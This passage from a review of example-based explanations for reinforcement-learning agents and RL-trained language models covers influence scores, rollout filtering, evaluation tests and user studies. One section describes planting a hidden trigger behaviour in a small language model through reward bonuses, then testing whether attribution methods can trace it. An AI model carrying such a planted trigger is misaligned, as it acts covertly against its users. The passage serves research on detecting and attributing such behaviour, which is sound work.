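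Two smaller tests come closer to evaluating single explanations. When Liu and colleagues kept the later data fixed, RL-IF agreed closely with the results of leaving out individual samples, though the agreement declined slowly from one round to five. TracIn agreed well over one round but not over longer periods. The recursion therefore seems to work for fixed-log replay.

In the other test, the FrozenLake comparison from the previous section, accounting for the new data raised RL-IF's correlation from 0.46 to 0.69. TracIn reached 0.54, though the uncertainty on both 0.46 and 0.54 is large. On this task, following a record through later updates helped only when the method also accounted for the new data.

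Liu and colleagues nevertheless built their filtering method, RINSE, on the version that needs less computation. RINSE trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the samples from those rounds, then returns to where the first of them began and trains again without the most harmful samples. On average over six tasks, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard training to reach the same performance, and it saved more rollouts than IIF in every task.

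Scoring and the second training pass added 62% to 128% to each round's computing time, so in Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took longer overall than standard training despite using less data. RINSE also ends the period early if the return starts to fall. With a fixed period, training in Ant and in a two-legged walking task was slow and erratic, so the gains come partly from the choice of period as well as from the scores.

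### Scoring a language model's answers

For language models, the unit of experience is usually a whole answer, and several methods from 2026 use gradients to decide which answers a model should learn from. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each answer by comparing its PPO gradient with the gradient from a set of reference solutions. Their method discards answers with negative scores and, among the rest, gives more weight to those with higher scores. It usually beat standard PPO in tests on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's share of correct answers to school maths problems rose from 40.3% to 46.1%.

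Shu and colleagues also found that, among answers that reached the correct result, those with negative scores more often contained faulty logic, nonsense or missing steps than those with positive scores. The reward depends only on the final result, so the gradient scores added information about the reasoning. But that information comes from the reference solutions, which were not available to standard PPO. An answer with sound reasoning may also score badly because it is written differently from the references.

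*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each gradient with the average gradient of its batch, which requires no reference solutions. This is close to Hu and colleagues' return target, whose gradient at the start of a round is the average over the buffer. Since the average includes the record itself, a record with a large gradient can shift the average enough to pass the filter. Suppose three gradients are 1 and a fourth is −4. The average is −0.25, so the filter keeps the fourth record and removes the other three. Jia and colleagues therefore also tested a version that compares each record only with the others, which would remove all four records in this example.

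On school maths problems, the filter raised a small model's accuracy to 54.8%, compared with 48.3% for plain GRPO and 47.2% before training. But discarding 5% of the answers at random gave 52.1%, with much more variation between runs. A gain from filtering is therefore weak evidence that the scores identified the right answers to discard. The batch average also isn't specific to any one action, so these scores can't explain why the model wrote one answer and not another.

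Scores computed for a specific target can reflect something more general than influence on that target. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

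## Testing whether the chosen examples explain the behaviour

There are five ways to test an example-based explanation: whether it matches the agent's output, whether removing the chosen examples changes the agent's behaviour, whether removing them has more effect than removing random ones, whether the explanation is stable across random seeds, and whether it is useful to people. These tests detect different errors, so a method can pass one and fail another.

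### What each test catches

*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate, a model made from the chosen examples, gives the same output as the agent. Measuring it shows when the examples explain the surrogate's choices instead of the agent's. The usual measure, the share of matching actions, needs a baseline because if an agent accelerates in 90% of states, a surrogate that always accelerates scores 90%. Methods that compute their scores on the agent's own network have no surrogate, so they don't need this test.

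The *removal* test trains the agent again without the examples and catches lookalikes, which resemble the current state but taught the agent nothing. If $S$ is the set of examples and $f$ the log-probability of the action, the support that disappears with them is

$$\Delta(S)=f(\theta)-f(\tilde\theta_{-S})$$

The terms are in the reverse order from the earlier definition, so a positive number here means support. The size of the change is more informative than whether the action changed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues retrained a grid-world agent without the trajectories that supposedly explained a move to the right, all four moves came out exactly equal. That counts as a changed decision, but moving right ranked no lower than any other move. The new agent had probably learned nothing about that cell.

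*Specificity* compares this change with the effect of removing random sets $R_1,\dots,R_m$ of the same size. It catches decisions so fragile that almost any removal would alter them. A simple summary is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random sets with }\Delta(R_j)\ge\Delta(S)}{1+m}$$

With 19 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and testing the explanation of one action takes 20 training runs. The random sets should come from the same period of training as the chosen examples and involve similar states. Otherwise the test is too easy to pass, as it was when Irfan and colleagues removed records from elsewhere in a driving agent's log.

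*Stability* means that the result survives a change of random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Checking for it helps catch conclusions that rest on one lucky run. If the data are fixed, researchers can directly compare the lists of examples from different seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for the trajectory clusters in the grid-world over five seeds. The leading cluster received 50% of the attributions on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Some of that spread may come from the clustering, which can differ between runs. An agent that gathers its own data never collects the same records twice, so researchers have to compare the kinds of record or the sizes of the removal effects instead.

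*Usefulness* is whether people do a task better with the examples than with no examples or random ones. This test detects explanations that are accurate but unreadable. The table shows the main methods' results, with a dash where no result is known.

| Method | Fidelity | Removal | Specificity | Stability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRL-Monitor | close fit, on the fitted batch only | – | – | – | – |
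| ProtoX | 93–96% of actions | – | – | – | – |
| PW-Net | 89% of actions in Pong | – | – | – | people did better at the task |
| Episodic memories | – | – | taught new agents better than random memories, slightly so in grids | – | – |
| Accountable controller | exact by design | fewer copies of a route, less use of it | – | – | – |
| Trajectory clusters | no surrogate | changed few grid actions, nearly all in Seaquest | – | shares varied over five seeds | people often agreed with the method |
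| D'BEAST (Irfan and colleagues) | exact replay | changed 47 of 47 choices | random removal changed none | one run per stage | – |
| PPO influence scores (Hu and colleagues) | no surrogate | return rose without harmful records | random removal did worse | three seeds | – |
| RL-IF (Liu and colleagues) | no surrogate | rank correlation of 0.2 with retraining | random scores near zero | – | – |

D'BEAST has the best evidence for single actions, and the prototype methods have the best evidence from people, but no method has strong evidence of both kinds. The entries for the PPO scores are about groups of harmful records, not single actions.

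### A planted behaviour with known causes

In most agents, nobody knows which experiences caused a behaviour, so there is no known answer to check an influence score against. Nautiyal created a case with a known answer by planting a behaviour in a language model. The resulting test kit, BehaviorTrace, is public.

The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz". Nautiyal first gave the model a short round of supervised training on ten examples, so that it would sometimes produce "QZXBT", and then trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO with four answers to each prompt. During the first 200 steps, about half of the answers were eligible for a bonus, and the program added 8 points to the reward of each eligible answer that contained "QZXBT". These boosted answers are the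 known causes of the behaviour. After training, Nautiyal tried 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for "QZXBT". Models from three seeds wrote "QZXBT" in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of them.

The removal test comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was on throughout training. Retraining without the boosted answers lowered the share of prompts that set off the response by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random did not change that share on any seed. The drops amount to seven, three and six of the 20 test prompts, so their sizes are rough, but the contrast with random removal is clear.

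The boosted answers were only part of the cause. On the first seed, the retrained model still gave the response to about 65% of the prompts, because it had already learned the association from the supervised examples. These earlier runs also predate the checks that later showed one run had accidentally continued from an old checkpoint.

### Why gradient size did as well as the targeted methods

Nautiyal then tested whether gradient methods could find the boosted answers. Each targeted method compared the gradient of a training step with the gradient of producing the trigger response, and picked as many answers as there were boosted ones. The control ranked steps by the size of their gradient and used no information about the behaviour. The table shows the share of picks that were correct.

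| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient (cosine) | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracInCP, a version of TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random picks from all of training | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Random picks from the bonus period | 47.5% | 47.6% | 44.3% |

The targeted methods score more than four times as high as random picks from all of training on two seeds, and nearly four times as high on the other. But random picks from just the period when the bonus was on would beat all of them.

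The way GRPO calculates advantages explains this. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0, 0, 0 and 8, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and these would be the same if the last answer had earned 1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups contained answers with different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients show when the bonus was active, whatever behaviour it rewarded.

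The targeted methods also had little chance to do better in this test. All the answers in a step shared one gradient, so no method could rank a boosted answer above an ordinary one from the same step. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 55% to 58%. The baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' method, which uses only recent records, scored zero because the bonus had ended long before those records.

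The same control would be worth running on other influence scores. In the earlier example of a driving agent with two parameters, the two records with the highest influence on slowing down also had the two largest gradients. Ranking the records by gradient size alone would have put these two in the same order, without reference to slowing down.

An earlier bug also made the score meaningless. To save memory, the first version of the program kept the gradient for only the first 65,536 of the model's parameters. Those covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary, and the trigger words were not among them. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.

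### Fluency and results that changed between runs

To distinguish between answers in the same step, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer, using the model after 100 steps. The training logs did not include the text of the answers, so the model wrote new ones, of which between 82% and 93% contained the trigger response. Nautiyal scored each method by the chance that it ranks an answer with the trigger response above one without it from the same group, where guessing would score 0.5.

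On the third seed, the model's fluency score (the average log-probability of the words in an answer) reached 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for gradient direction. Fluency did at least as well as the gradients on the same set of answers for all three seeds.

Fluency works here because the model has nearly finished learning the behaviour. If the model writes the response with probability 0.9 where it belongs, any other word there has a probability of at most 0.1, which lowers the log-probability by at least 2.2. An answer without the response is therefore unlikely in general, so a score that follows likelihood will separate the two groups without measuring influence. The effect was weakest for the model that produced the response least consistently, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

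Nautiyal next removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. What remained depended on the seed:

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The second seed alone suggests that direction matters and size does not, but the first seed suggests the opposite. Even with the second seed's model unchanged, a new set of answers lowered the result for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The usual confidence intervals left out the variation between sets of answers and between training runs, because they came from resampling the answers within one set.

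A further weakness of this part of the study is that the model never trained on the new answers, so they cannot have taught it anything. The test measures whether a gradient can detect the behaviour in an answer, rather than whether the answer caused it. Detection is easier to define than causation, but even the detection test gave no stable result.

### A signal in the trigger words

Nautiyal took the gradient for the words of the trigger response alone and compared it with two targets. On all three seeds, it aligned better with a target made from the same words where they occurred in real answers than with one made by placing the response artificially at the start of a reply. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the first target and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 for the second, where zero means no alignment. The gradient depends on the context in which the words appear, so a target from the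 wrong context can point away from the behaviour it is supposed to represent.

The gradient of a whole answer mixes the few words that show the behaviour with many that don't, and the signal disappears. Scoring parts of an answer separately may therefore work better than scoring it whole. But two gradients would be expected to align somewhat when both come from producing the same word in similar contexts, and this comparison did not identify any boosted answers. A behaviour such as flattery, which can be spread over a whole answer, may leave no such signal.

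The study covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word that a text search could find. It applied the fluency control only to the direction and size scores, not to the other gradient methods. The link between gradient size and the bonus depends on how GRPO scales its advantages, and may be weaker in PPO. These limits make it unsafe to conclude that influence scores fail in general. It is safer to conclude that a score several times better than chance is weak evidence that a method found the responsible experiences when it comes from a single run without these controls.

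### What people learn from examples of an agent's behaviour

Few studies show people past experiences and test whether they can then predict the agent's behaviour or find its faults. User studies are uncommon across the whole field. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that a later version of the survey by Milani and colleagues found them in only 16 of 74 papers.

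Many studies ask people whether they find an explanation satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these ratings measure opinions and should accompany measures of what people can do. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next intermediate goal, or to say what change in the situation would make it act differently. Predictions of the next action are easy to check, but the action may also be easy to guess. Testing goal predictions requires several agents trained on different rewards, and intermediate goals have no agreed definition.

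Asking people to predict the agent's next action is an especially problematic test of example-based explanations, because they can copy the answer if the explanation shows a nearly identical state and the action taken there. A better test would show the examples for one state and ask people to predict the action in another.

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four agents to play MsPacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw the explanations and chose among the four goals. One kind of explanation was a video of what the agent did after a similar recorded situation. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation and rated from 1 to 5 how well it helped them understand the goal.

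| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of important parts of the image | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The video was clearly the most useful, and 44 people got at least three of its four questions right. People rated a description of the next action almost as highly, although it hardly helped them, so the ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. People were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 271 of their answers about the videos, but about 43% of those were wrong.

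Identifying the agent trained to lose a life is the closest task in this study to detecting a fault. With the videos, people identified its goal 45% of the time. In 28% of cases they mistook it for the agent that hunts ghosts, and in 21% for the one that tries to survive. A short clip of an agent meeting a ghost can fit all three goals.

These results show that watching an agent helps people work out what it is trying to do, but not that it matters whether the clip shows a similar situation. A clip from a random moment would also show the agent pursuing its goal, and Towers and colleagues did not include such clips. They also did not test whether the recorded situation had influenced the agent's decision.

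Other studies have useful designs but answer somewhat different questions. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 82 people saw examples of an agent's behaviour and answered questions about its abilities and limitations. The examples came from situations such as unusually frequent, rare or uncertain ones, so they summarised the agent's behaviour rather than explaining a particular decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) compares three sets of ten recorded runs: from random starting points, from states where the agent was most certain of its action, and from states chosen to cover as much of the environment as possible. People then judged how the agent would perform from new starting points. The random set is the kind of control the MsPacman study lacked.

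Two studies explained actions with artificial states instead of past ones. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), 60 people tried to work out which objects in a shooting game a flawed agent could not see. Each explanation was an altered game image in which the agent would have acted differently. In early trials, people felt overwhelmed when they could go back to individual examples or replay the videos, which is a reason to keep lists of examples short. In *RACCER* (2023), people studied ten states with the agent's actions and explanations, then predicted its actions. Either task would also work for testing explanations based on past experiences.

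Alabdulkarim and colleagues did measure prediction, but their explanations were sentences about sources of reward. Among 81 people, 86% of those who read the sentences predicted the agent's route correctly both times, compared with 55% of those who saw only the correct answers. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference was 18 people against 11. Those who read the sentences did not predict significantly better than those who saw heat maps or Q-values. People who called an explanation useful also tended to predict correctly, so self-reports are not always misleading, but researchers can check them only by measuring performance too.

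### Convincing examples that played no part

*XRL-Bench* (2024), which presents a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasiveness. Examples are especially prone to this because a past state that looks like the current one seems to need no further argument. For example, someone who saw the last detour taken by the robot at the doorway would predict its next action correctly and might rate the explanation highly, even though the record of that detour did not affect its choice.

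The mistake matters when someone acts on the explanation. A developer who wants the robot to take the short way might delete the last detour from the log and retrain the robot, but its behaviour would not change. A safety inspector might conclude that the robot prefers the detour because past detours went well, and never ask whether the robot has fallen down the stairs.

The opposite mistake is to reject an experience that did matter because it looks irrelevant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid to measure how far the attributed trajectories were from the states they explained. For most states, the average distance was more than six cells. With the original clustering method, every state's explanation included at least one trajectory that did not pass through it. Since the method attributes an action to a whole cluster, some of these distant trajectories may have had no influence.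 But if even some of the attributions are right, people who choose experiences by how relevant they look will miss real causes.

A more demanding study would ask people what the agent would do if it had not learned from a given example, then check their answers by retraining the agent without it. One group could see the most influential examples, another the most similar states, and a third random states with the same action. The robot would still take the detour if it had not learned from the last detour, but it would take the short way if it had not learned from the fall. Someone who has seen only the last detour, and believes that it caused the choice because it looks so similar, will wrongly predict that the robot would change its route without it.
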